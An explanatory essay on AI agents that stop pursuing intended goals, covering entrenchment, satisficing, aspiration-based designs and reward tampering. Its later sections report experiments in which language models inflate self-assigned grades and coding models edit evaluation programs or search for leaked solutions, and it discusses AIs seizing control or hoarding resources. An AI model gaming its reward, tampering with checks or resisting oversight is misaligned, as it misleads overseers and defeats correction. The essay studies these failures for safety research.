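# When AI agents stop pursuing their goals: wireheading, shutdown-seeking and other forms of collapse

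## What it means for an agent to stop optimising

Agent collapse is the loss of useful goal-directed behaviour in an AI system after a change in what the system believes. The system may discover a trick that satisfies its goal, learn that the goal is out of reach, or work out that switching itself off would serve the goal best. It may still be maximising something very well, but it has stopped doing the work people built it for.

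A delivery robot in an office building is a simple example. The robot carries parcels to the mail room, where a scanner at the door reads each label and adds one to the robot's count for the day. When the robot learns that the scanner will accept the same label any number of times, it stays at the door and holds one old label under the scanner. Parcels pile up elsewhere, even though none of the robot's parts has failed and its count is higher than ever.

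The robot is an agent, a system that chooses actions based on what it observes. In the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, an agent's behaviour depends on its prior knowledge, past experience, the stimuli it receives, its goals or preferences, and its abilities. The textbook's definition is broad and includes even a thermostat. An agent's objective is whatever its choices in fact maximise, which may differ from what its designers intended. Here the designers wanted parcels in the mail room, but the robot's choices maximise the count. The count is also the robot's reward signal, the number an agent receives from its environment or trainer as a measure of how well it is doing. A utility function is a more general rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. It can cover things the agent never perceives, such as whether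 a parcel really arrived.

Since actions rarely have certain results, an agent needs a way to score a gamble. The standard score is expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given the action. The same textbook's section *One-Off Decisions* calculates this for a delivery robot. The robot can take a short route with a 20% chance of an accident on the stairs or a long route with a 1% chance, and it can wear pads that soften a fall but add weight. The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best 100. On the short route with pads, an accident has utility 35 and a safe trip 95, so the expected utility is 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83. The short route without pads comes to 80.6, the long route without them to 79.2, and the long route with them to 74.55, so the robot should wear the pads and take the short route. On this scale, an outcome has utility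 35 if the agent is indifferent between it and a lottery with a 35% chance of the best outcome and a 65% chance of the worst.

### AIXI, an ideal agent

Several arguments about collapse concern AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, which nobody can build. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes AIXI as working in cycles. In each cycle it acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Before acting, AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced everything it has observed so far, and treats each as a guess about how the world works. It favours simpler guesses by halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program counts four times as much as a 12-bit one. AIXI then looks ahead to the end of its life, computes the weighted average of total future reward for each action,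 and takes the action with the highest average. It learns by discarding programs that predict the wrong observation.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average across all computable worlds when simpler worlds weigh more, though another agent may beat it in a particular world. However, AIXI is not computable, so no computer can run it exactly. Because it considers only computable worlds, it also cannot appear in any world it considers. It reasons as if from outside, which makes it an awkward model for an agent that might be damaged or switched off, although the paper cites recent work that extends the theory to agents embedded in their worlds.

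Hutter's AIXI, which maximises a reward signal from outside, is useful here because it never miscalculates. If an argument shows that AIXI would do nothing useful in some situation, the problem must be in its objective or beliefs, and more intelligence would not help. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends the model to a wide class of utility functions, so the same reasoning can apply to agents that care about something other than reward.

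### How one fact can stop the robot

Suppose the office robot cares only about its count at the end of the day and has three options. If it goes out to deliver, it has an 80% chance of registering 20 parcels and a 20% chance of falling on the stairs after 5, so its expected count is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17. If it waits on its charging dock, colleagues will register 2 parcels under its code. It expects the scanner to ignore a repeat scan of an old label, so rescanning one has an expected count of 0. The table shows these expected counts and how they change as the robot's beliefs change.

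| Case | What the robot believes | Deliver | Wait | Rescan | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | Nothing new | 17 | 2 | 0 | Deliver |
| Flat objective | The day's count is void and will stay at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | All equal |
| Undefined objective | Every action carries a lottery ticket with unlimited wins and losses | No value | No value | No value | No answer |
| Useless best action: a trick | The scanner accepts repeats | 17 | 2 | 500 | Rescan |
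| Useless best action: doing nothing | Colleagues will do the whole round, under the robot's code, if it idles | 17 | 19 | 0 | Wait |
| Breakdown | Nothing new, but its planning software fails | 17 | 2 | 0 | Deliver, but it does not |

A flat objective scores every available action the same, and so gives no reason to choose between them. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* makes the general point that if an agent prefers no outcome to any other, it does not matter what it does. The robot will still do something, and what it does will depend on details of its program. If the program replaces the best action found so far only when it finds a higher score, then on a tie it will keep whichever action it examined first. If that happens to be delivering, the robot goes on delivering and nobody notices anything. Exact ties are also easily broken. If the objective gives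 even a slight weight to saving battery, the objective is no longer flat, and waiting on the dock becomes the best action.

If the objective is undefined, the options have no scores, so they cannot tie. Suppose each ticket credits the robot with 2 parcels with probability 1/2, debits 4 with probability 1/4, credits 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The average is then 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., which never settles on a value, and adding 17 for a day's deliveries does not change that. The textbook makes it an axiom of rationality that an agent can compare any two outcomes, because the agent has to act anyway and so ranks them at least implicitly. An undefined objective violates that axiom. Unlimited stakes are not the only possible cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) also lists incomparable goods and imprecise probabilities among the main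 challenges to expected utility theory. A goal may also refer to something that the agent's new picture of the world does not contain, which is known as an ontological crisis.

An agent that reasons like AIXI could have an undefined objective from the start, even if nobody offers it a lottery. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and whose utility depends on what it perceives. Because some short programs produce enormous numbers, de Blanc could construct a series of environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so that infinitely many of them each add at least 1 to the sum that defines expected utility. If a computable utility function has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is therefore either infinite or undefined. If the function has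 no lower limit either, the expected utility is undefined.

De Blanc considers a bounded utility function the simplest remedy. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already proved that, under such probabilities, a computable utility function gives finite, well-defined averages only if it is bounded. Upper and lower limits on the robot's count would give the lottery a definite value again, and delivering would be the better choice. Hutter's original AIXI avoids the problem in the same way, because its finite lifetime and finite set of possible rewards limit the total.

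One example from Wyeth and Hutter fits neither case neatly. An agent may press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* gives a reward of 1 − 1/*t*. The reward is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Every plan has a definite score and any two plans can be compared, but no plan is best because waiting one more step always increases the reward. An agent that follows this reasoning at every step never presses the button and receives nothing. Hutter seems to have had a similar danger in mind when he remarked that immortality can cause laziness. The example assumes that the agent does not discount the future, and a suitable discount would remove the problem.

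In the two cases where the highest-scoring action is useless, nothing is wrong with the scores. The robot at the scanner compares 500 with 17 and picks 500, so it is optimising as well as it ever did. It fails only by the standard of its designers, who wanted something else. Rescanning is a small instance of wireheading, which means taking control of the measurement of success instead of achieving what it was meant to measure. The highest-scoring action can also be more drastic than waiting on a dock. Hutter guessed that AIXI would probably kill itself if its upbringing led it to believe that death brings maximal reward forever, and that the same agent with the same objective probably would not if it expected minimal reward.

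In a breakdown, the robot's observations still support delivering, but it fails to act on them correctly because it forms a belief that its evidence does not support, its plan runs in a circle, or a command never reaches the motors. A false belief alone is not a breakdown. If somebody sends the robot a convincing but mistaken notice that the day's count is void, it reasons correctly from the information it has, and its objective is flat given what it believes. Language-model agents, which work by producing text and calling software tools, can break down in this sense, but AIXI cannot because it makes no errors of reasoning.

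I think that to judge whether an agent has stopped optimising, one has to settle what its objective was before the change, from its program or from its choices in many different situations, and then ask whether that same objective still explains what it does. Otherwise, anything can be described as a perfect optimiser. A commenter on Rohin Shah's essay *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* gave the example of a rock, which is perfect at holding its molecules together. By that standard, a frozen robot maximises staying frozen, and no agent ever stops optimising. Shah himself argues that an intelligent system need not pursue a goal at all, though he expects that economic pressure would by default produce systems that do. A system without a goal cannot lose it in any of the ways described here, although it can still malfunction.

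The cases also respond differently to incentives. Suppose the designers add a bonus to the count on days when the robot really delivers. With a flat objective, even a tiny bonus gets the robot moving. The robot on the dock needs a bonus of more than 2 parcels, and the robot at the scanner needs one of more than 483. Under an undefined objective, no finite bonus changes anything, and after a breakdown the robot needs a repair. Such a bonus is hard to design because it requires a measure of real deliveries that the robot can't trick, and the robot went to the scanner in the first place because the designers had no such measure.

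### Neighbouring cases

Agents also stop for ordinary reasons. A robot told to deliver twelve parcels has finished its task if it parks after the twelfth. The textbook's account of delivery robots distinguishes a fixed set of goals like this from ongoing requests, such as delivering mail whenever it arrives. Stopping counts as collapse only if the agent has work left to do, so parking after the twelfth parcel could be a failure if the robot's orders were ongoing.

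Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, drew the boundary more widely, to include any way that a very powerful AI might halt. They listed completion of the AI's task alongside software bugs, tampering with its own reward function, and the conclusion that its goals are arbitrary. They also included a case in which the objective is flat because the universe already contains infinite value, so no action changes the total. They thought halting at such a late stage improbable but dangerous, because everything the AI controlled might stop with it, including critical infrastructure. The cause of the halt hardly affects that danger, but it matters a good deal for prevention, since a cap on utility does nothing to prevent a software bug.

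Inability also resembles collapse but is usually distinct from it. A robot with a broken wheel cannot deliver, but its objective still ranks the actions it has left, and calling an engineer probably scores higher than sitting still. If the damage leaves the robot with no action that could affect its delivery count, and the robot knows this, its objective scores every action the same, so inability and collapse are the same event in this case.

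A change of goals can look much like collapse from outside. If the building's owners retrain the robot to clean floors, the parcels pile up just as they did when it stood at the scanner, but the robot now pursues clean floors as hard as it once pursued its count. The two cases differ in which part of expected utility changes. A new goal changes the utilities that the agent attaches to outcomes. When the robot learned about the scanner, it valued a high count exactly as before but changed its estimate of how to get one.

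## Why reaching a goal need not end the pursuit of it

The robot that parks after its twelfth parcel suggests that we could easily make agents safe by giving them small goals with an upper limit, which they can reach and then stop. De Blanc's cap on utility, which he proposed as a fix for undefined objectives, would seem to have the same benefit, because an agent at the cap has nothing left to gain.

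But an agent can reach the cap without being sure that it has. *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, becoming more certain that there are ten always serves its goal better than doing nothing. Bostrom feared that such an agent would turn most of the available resources into infrastructure, at humanity's expense.

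### The entrenchment argument

An agent that has reached its goal may keep working to become ever more certain that it has. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) call this behaviour entrenchment. They derive it from three assumptions about the agent, using the example of an AI that has to make a thousand paperclips.

Assuming the agent maximises expected utility, it will act for even the smallest gain. It would try to go from 99.9% to 99.95% certain of success if doing so had no downside.

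They also assume that the agent gives some probability to every event that could happen but need not. It is therefore never completely certain that it has succeeded, since its camera may be faulty or its memory of making the paperclips may be false. An agent that reasons like AIXI meets this assumption, because some program in which the paperclips are fake will always fit what it has seen.

An agent that values only having made at least a thousand paperclips loses nothing by making more, and it has no other use for its time, steel or electricity.

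Suppose success is worth 1,000,000 points and failure is worth nothing. When the agent is 99.9% sure of success, doing nothing has an expected utility of 999,000. Recounting its paperclips helps only because it may reveal a shortfall, which the agent can then fix. If recounting and fixing any shortfall halves the chance of failure, expected utility rises by 500 points. The next recount adds 250, the one after that 125, and so on. The agent stops when the next gain is smaller than the number of points it would give up to get it.

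| Cost of one recount, in points | Recounts before the agent stops | Remaining chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 in 64,000 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 in 512,000 |
| 0 | It never stops | Ever closer to zero |

Even a tiny penalty for each recount stops this agent quite soon. Cutting the penalty to a tenth leads to only three more recounts, and everything the agent could do after reaching 99.9% is worth at most 1,000 points in total. The halving assumption is also generous, because if the camera is faulty, a tenth look through it adds very little information. The agent might then give up earlier, or it might decide to build a better camera.

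Goldstein and Robinson expect an unchecked agent to keep using up resources until it competes with humanity for them. As they note, this requires that the agent can raise its chance of success without lowering it more in some other way. Seizing a steelworks, for example, might provoke people into destroying the paperclips the agent has already made. How much that deters the agent depends on its exact goal. If a thousand paperclips must exist next year, a fight with humanity is a serious risk. If the agent only has to have made a thousand at some point, nobody can undo a success, so a fight could only cost it the chance to fix the problem if it had in fact failed.

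### Would a simple agent not just stop?

If asked to delete a file, an agent that meets all three assumptions would delete it and then keep checking whether it had failed, because it prefers even a laborious and nearly useless check to doing nothing. A natural objection is that a sensible program would delete the file and halt, since ruling out every remote way of having failed is far harder than the task itself. That difficulty explains why the agent would delete the file first, but it gives the agent no reason to stop afterwards.

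The objection is stronger against the assumptions themselves. An ordinary program stops after deleting a file because its code ends there, however likely it is that the disk misreported the deletion. An agent that learned by trial and error may stop too, if extra checks never increased its reward in training. So the entrenchment argument gives little reason to fear simple agents, and how far it applies to a very capable AI depends on how closely that AI resembles a maximiser.

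Having several goals can make an AI stop checking any one of them sooner. A robot that also has parcels to deliver will leave the paperclips after a few recounts, because delivering parcels is a better use of its time, but it will still be busy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People stop wanting oxygen when they have enough, but many never stop wanting to improve the world, so their preferences as a whole have no limit. Similarly, an AI would keep going if it had even one goal that it could never quite satisfy, or never be certain of having satisfied. Even a superintelligence that cared only about painting one car red could use extra energy to make sure the car was red, and then build defences so that nobody could ever paint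 it blue. An AI that had captured its own reward signal might guard it for the same reason.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely at least one of them has no limit. That seems plausible, though for the AI to keep pursuing a goal, there would also have to be no downside large enough to outweigh its small remaining doubt about whether it has reached that goal.

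### Exact targets, deadlines and costs

Asking for exactly a thousand paperclips gives the agent a reason not to make spares, since an extra paperclip would probably spoil a correct total. Goldstein and Robinson accept that this ends the overproduction, but point out that the agent may still count and recount the paperclips. If more computing power improves counting, the agent still has a reason to seek more resources.

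A deadline does more to end the pursuit. If the agent has to make a thousand paperclips before midnight, nothing it does after midnight can change whether it succeeded, so it then has no reason either to continue or to stop. But it may already have entrenched itself by then. An agent that is unsure of the time may also keep working in case its clock is fast, as Goldstein and Robinson note. Telling the agent to finish "as soon as possible" does not set a deadline. It discourages checks that would delay the paperclips, but not checks afterwards.

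The third solution is to penalize the agent for acting, which stopped the agent in the table after a handful of recounts. The penalty has to be part of the agent's own objective, because an electricity bill that its owners pay does not deter it. The penalty also has to cover every means the agent might find. If it covers only the agent's own electricity use, the agent can persuade people to do the counting or run the recounts on somebody else's computers.

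Goldstein and Robinson themselves favour the goal of being shut down, partly because an agent that has shut down can't go on making sure.

### Agents that settle for good enough

Designers could keep the goal but drop the assumption that the agent maximises. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) traces this idea to Herbert Simon, who used "satisficing" to mean aiming for an acceptable level instead of the best possible one. For example, a person looking for an apartment stops at one that is good enough.

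The word "satisficer" covers two different agents. One is a maximiser with a cap on its utility, which gets no credit for more than, say, nine paperclips. It still maximises, so it entrenches itself. The other accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of an agent with a target of nine paperclips that stops once it is 90% sure of having made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. This agent does stop, but it also accepts some strange gambles. One commenter on Armstrong's post observed that it would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten, even though this would almost certainly leave it with none.

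Armstrong mainly worried that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program might turn itself into a maximiser, as an easy way to reach its target. A commenter called BruceyB gave an example. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so her expected total is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would refuse the nine and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. Sally can therefore reach her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

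Another commenter replied that Sally would not need to rewrite herself if she chose a whole plan in advance instead of one move at a time. She could plan to refuse the nine, though she would then behave exactly as a maximiser does. With an easier target she would not need to do either, but her rule would still allow her to become a maximiser, because that also meets the target. A satisficer that takes the first acceptable plan it finds will probably find a modest one if its target is modest. Armstrong concluded that, without very careful safeguards, people should assume that satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers, but the game-show example supports this only for targets that are hard to reach.

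The discussion under the post also covered a stricter rule, under which the agent's expected utility must never fall below the threshold once it has reached it. This rule would lead to collapse instead of entrenchment, because the agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, so that no bad news could lower its expected utility.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a more practical objection to satisficers and to quantilisers, which choose at random among the top few per cent of actions. It argues that the safety they provide would not justify limiting an agent's planning in every task, including harmless ones.

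### Aiming for a range

A satisficer has to reach a minimum but is still free to maximise. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, instead designs agents that aim for a range, which the project calls an aspiration. For example, an AI managing the climate might have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. There are usually many ways to reach such a range, and the hope is that the agent can choose a safe one.

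In the simplest version, the agent has to make the average of some total equal a target. It uses a model of its environment to work out the lowest and highest averages it could achieve. If the target lies between them, it finds one action that tends to fall short and one that tends to overshoot, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target. It then adjusts the target for the next step.

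SatisfIA illustrates this with an agent that can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and has a target of one apple in total. If it buys none on the first day, its final total will be between 0 and 1, with a midpoint of 0.5. If it buys one, the total will be between 1 and 2, with a midpoint of 1.5. The target is halfway between the midpoints, so the agent tosses a coin. It then aims for the midpoint of the option it chose, which in either case means buying another half an apple on average, so it tosses again on the second day. It ends up with no apples a quarter of the time, one apple half the time and two apples a quarter of the time. The average is one apple, but the agent misses the target half the time. With a cruder method, which chooses at random between maximising and minimising, an agent could meet a target for global temperature on average by gambling between an ice age and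 a runaway greenhouse effect.

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extended the method to goals with several measures, such as buying ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. They proved that their algorithm keeps the averages within the target range if the range is achievable, the agent's model is correct, and the environment is finite and never returns to an earlier state. They could not prove how long one preparatory step takes, but their experiments on random tree-shaped environments suggest that the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of measures.

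The proof covers whether the agent reaches the target, but not whether it does so safely. SatisfIA worked through some simple safety rules using the example of an agent that needs fourteen apples within a week and can harvest or eat up to six a day. A rule meant to keep its remaining target moderate made it harvest the maximum on the first two days. A rule meant to keep each day's harvest moderate made it do nothing for four days and then harvest the maximum on the last two. The project attributes these results to the rules accounting for only one step ahead, and it has proposed rules that account for more.

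Designers partly determine whether an aspiration-based agent would stop. In SatisfIA's models, a task ends in a final state, and the agent then does nothing until somebody gives it a new task. In *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, Heitzig adds that the required probability of success should be well below 100%, because otherwise the agent would maximise that probability. An agent that needs only a 95% chance of success and already has 99.9% does not need another recount.

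A critic replied to Heitzig that a world of 10% paperclips and 90% other things that people do not care about is no better than a world of paperclips. Heitzig answered that people might survive an agent that converted only 10% of the world, and that he considers non-maximising agents necessary for safety but not sufficient. SatisfIA has also set aside whether its agents might get other agents to maximise for them, which is close to Armstrong's worry. The project assumes a hard-coded decision rule, separate from the agent's model of the world, which rules out agents that consist of a single large neural network.

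### Satisfying an AI's cheap preferences

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) considers an AI that has picked up preferences its developers did not intend. Some of these may take very little to satisfy. If the AI wants high scores from whatever grades its work, for example, the developers can give it high scores. The paper proposes doing so as long as they do not catch the AI undermining their control, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

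To find the right payment, the developers offer the AI a choice on real tasks between a guaranteed payment and a gamble with a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome. They adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent. If that thing is worth 1 to the AI and the neutral outcome 0, the payment is worth about 0.99.

The AI can now gain at most 0.01 by seizing control, and it loses 0.99 if it fails and ends up with the neutral outcome. If it fully trusts the developers to deliver the promised reward, it should rebel only when its chance of success exceeds 99%. If it thinks they are only 60% likely to deliver it, the threshold falls to 0.6 × 0.99, or about 59%. This AI may still be a maximiser that is never certain of anything, so the proposal does not remove the causes of entrenchment. It discourages further effort by giving the AI something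 to lose if it fails, which would not deter an AI that is sure of winning. Redwood Research accepts that the method would fail with AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

The method also assumes that the AI's preferences concern each task separately. Developers cannot run repeated trials with an AI that wants them to store its weights for ever, because they either store them or they don't. The AI must also reveal what it wants. When the proposal's author tried a version of the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having such preferences. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in the other it declined to choose. Two trials provide little evidence about whether the denials were accurate.

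The most serious objection is that once an AI's easily satisfied preferences are met, its remaining preferences could drive its behavior. If 90% of an AI's motivation is a wish for high scores and 10% is a wish for power, giving it high scores leaves power as its main unmet goal, although it would still risk losing those scores if it misbehaved. Developers would therefore need good evidence that nearly all of the AI's unintended preferences are easy to satisfy, which is harder than finding a few that are. Redwood Research thinks the approach would work best for an AI that mostly wants to help but cuts corners to score well. If it no longer had to worry about its score, it might do better work on problems that people cannot easily check.

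An AI that already has its reward might also do less work, because the wish for a high score may be what keeps it trying after its code has failed the tests for the tenth time. Reviewers of the proposal disagreed sharply. Some thought a loss of usefulness was nearly certain, while others struggled to see why there would be any. Developers can measure any loss before they deploy the AI widely, and a little extra training might restore its effort, but that training might also teach it to want more than the developers can easily give.

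## Agents that take over their own reward signal

Redwood Research's proposal to reward an AI with high scores assumes that the developers control the scores. An agent that could reach the scoring mechanism might give itself high scores and skip the work. This is called wireheading, after experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats could press a button to send current through electrodes in their brains. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the rats became addicted to pressing the button and even forgot to eat and sleep. Rats normally get pleasure from things they need, such as food, but the current gave them pleasure without the food.

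In a machine, sensors measure the world, a program called the reward function turns their readings into a number, and the agent receives that number as its reward signal. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. The office robot would tamper with the function if it edited the software to add 1,000 for every scan. It tampers with the inputs when it holds an old label under the scanner, because the scans no longer depend on parcels. Another example of input tampering is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

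An agent can also earn undeserved reward without tampering with the measurement. Suppose the robot delivers twenty light envelopes and ignores the heavy boxes. Every scan is of a real parcel and the count is correct, but the count is a poor measure of what the designers wanted. They could fix this by giving more credit for heavy boxes, but that would not help against a robot that can write the total itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) therefore treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, the broader term for earning high reward in ways the designers did not intend.

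Some writers reserve "wireheading" for tampering with the reward function. What counts as wireheading also depends on what the designers consider part of the measurement. A mathematical description of the robot's world lists states, actions and rewards, but does not label any state as "the scanner".

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and also writes a program for the box, which can change the world's response before the agent observes it. The box initially passes everything on unchanged.

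They considered four agents that all reason like AIXI but have different objectives.

| Agent | What it values | What it makes the box show | Does it still see the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | High rewards, each between 0 and 1 | A reward of 1 at every step | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as success, the sooner the better | Those observations | No |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Something easy to predict | No |
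| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible worlds as it can | It does not use the box consistently | Yes |

The reward-seeking agent has to choose between the box and honest work without being sure that the box exists. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and *r* the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. To favor honest work, Ring and Orseau assume that if there is no box, trying to use it earns nothing while honest work earns a perfect 1. Using the box is then worth at least *p* per step, and honest work is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*). The agent will therefore use the box if *p* is above 1/(2 − *r*), and possibly at lower values too. If honest work earns 0.6 per step when the box exists, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 71%. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 91%.

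A goal-seeking agent needs much less convincing, because each step of delay halves the value of success. If reaching the goal would take 10 steps in reality but the box could display a success in 3, the fake success is worth 2⁷ = 128 times as much as the real one. The agent therefore uses the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/128, or about 0.8%.

The prediction-seeking agent makes many mistakes while learning how a complicated world works. It makes fewer while learning that there is a box that can show it the output of a program it writes. It can then have the box show it an endless row of zeros and predict every one of them. The zeros would be useless to the knowledge-seeking agent, which would learn nothing about the outside world from the output of its own program.

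Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for a general AI. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, considered this agent's objective too specialised to solve the problem for agents in general. A robot that wants only to learn, for example, has no particular reason to deliver parcels. Hibbard also remarked that Ring and Orseau's formally written arguments about the other three agents are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau called them "arguments" for "statements", and avoided "proof" and "theorem" where they could not give one.

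The calculation for the reward-seeking agent is sound, but it assumes the agent has already explored enough to be confident about the box. An agent that earns a steady 0.9 without the box might never try it. The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only an agent that already knows the true environment, and Ring and Orseau only expected that an agent still learning would behave similarly.

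The reward-seeking agent only has to fake its reward, so it still sees everything else accurately. It could use that information to protect the box, so it might not be harmless.

### When manipulation always beats work

Africa and Ting give a short proof for the case where the agent has no doubt that manipulation works. They distinguish the reward the agent receives, which depends on its observations, from the reward its designers intended, which depends on the true state of the world. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent discounts the future by a factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, so a reward of 1 is worth γ if it comes one step later and γ² if it comes two steps later. They make three assumptions:

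- Some manipulating action, *w*, brings an expected reward of 1.
- No honest action brings an expected reward above some limit *r*, which is less than 1.
- The agent can choose *w* in every state.

Choosing *w* for ever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ), and no plan can be worth more. Suppose the agent instead works honestly for one step and then does whatever is best. It gets at most *r* now and at most γ/(1 − γ) later. The difference between the two plans is at least

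1/(1 − γ) − *r* − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − *r*,

which is greater than zero. Even one step of honest work makes the agent worse off, however little or much it cares about the future.

If an honest task earns at most 0.6 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, manipulating the reward signal forever is worth 10. Working for one step and then manipulating is worth at most 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, and working forever is worth at most 6.

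This result depends on the assumptions that the agent can't do the task perfectly and that manipulation is never punished. If the agent could do the task perfectly, *r* would be 1 and it would gain nothing from manipulation. Manipulation goes unpunished because *w* is always available and always gives full reward. If each manipulation instead carried a 10% risk that the designers would notice and cut off all future reward, manipulating forever would be worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3. This is less than the 6 that an honest agent would get from 0.6 per step. With these numbers, honesty becomes the better plan at a risk of about 7.4%, or about 0.7% for a more patient agent with γ at 0.99.

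The proof also concerns the best plan for an agent whose objective is the reward it receives. Training with rewards might instead produce an agent that has a different objective or never discovers *w*.

### Language models that grade themselves

To see what training does in practice, Africa and Ting let two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, grade their own work. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. An external measure also scored every answer. For the summaries this was ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording overlaps with a reference summary.

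Training ran for 500 rounds under each of three conditions. In the control condition, the reward was the external score. In the "honest" condition, the model also gave itself a grade between 0 and 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The "honest" and "selfgrade" conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them came from the model's control over its reward.

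On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. In the selfgrade condition, it reached about 0.92 for summaries but about 0.20 for film reviews. They suggest that the incentive to manipulate the reward is stronger when a task is ambiguous, because honest work is less certain to earn reward.

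The models also overrated their summaries when they had nothing to gain from it, by about 0.55 in the honest condition. Inflation on the other two tasks was close to zero or negative in that condition. Control over the reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation for summaries. Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from the measure, because a good summary can use different words from the reference and score poorly on ROUGE. A model that graded such a summary fairly would seem to overrate it.

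The selfgrade condition helps explain Llama's fall in accuracy, because a correct answer earned nothing unless the model chose to grade it higher. Once the model gave everything top marks, all answers earned the same reward, and nothing in training favoured a good summary over a bad one. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the manipulation as two sources of reward that add up, but accuracy itself earned no reward in this condition. Mistral may simply have stayed accurate because training did not favour wrong answers over right ones.

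The experiment shows that ordinary training can push a model towards manipulating its reward when doing so is as easy as writing a higher number. The models did not have to discover a hidden weakness or plan how to exploit it. Africa and Ting acknowledge this limitation and the small number of models and tasks, and say that larger models might either refrain from manipulating their reward or do it more subtly.

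### Tampering by larger models

Larger models often earn undeserved reward without changing how it is measured. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave recent coding models hard programming problems, and nearly all of the models searched for a leaked copy of the solution. This is reward hacking, but a copied solution still has to pass the original test.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) counted tampering separately. It gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, tasks such as processing data and speeding up code. An episode counted as tampering if the model changed the evaluation instead of improving its solution, for instance by editing the program that checks the work. In one case, a model reasoned that it could change the number of iterations in a speed test to make its code appear faster without speeding it up much.

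The share of runs with any kind of exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. OpenAI's o3 used exploits in 11.8% of runs, most often by tampering. Across all models, however, skipping required steps and finding leaked answers together made up 55% of exploits, so tampering accounted for less than half.

Thaman also compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but had much less reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the tasks in only 0.6% of runs. This fits the idea that training on rewards teaches models to pursue the reward, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways. All 13 models exploited harder versions of the tasks more often. The two Claude models that never exploited the original tasks did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs on the harder versions, increases too small to be conclusive for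 either model alone.

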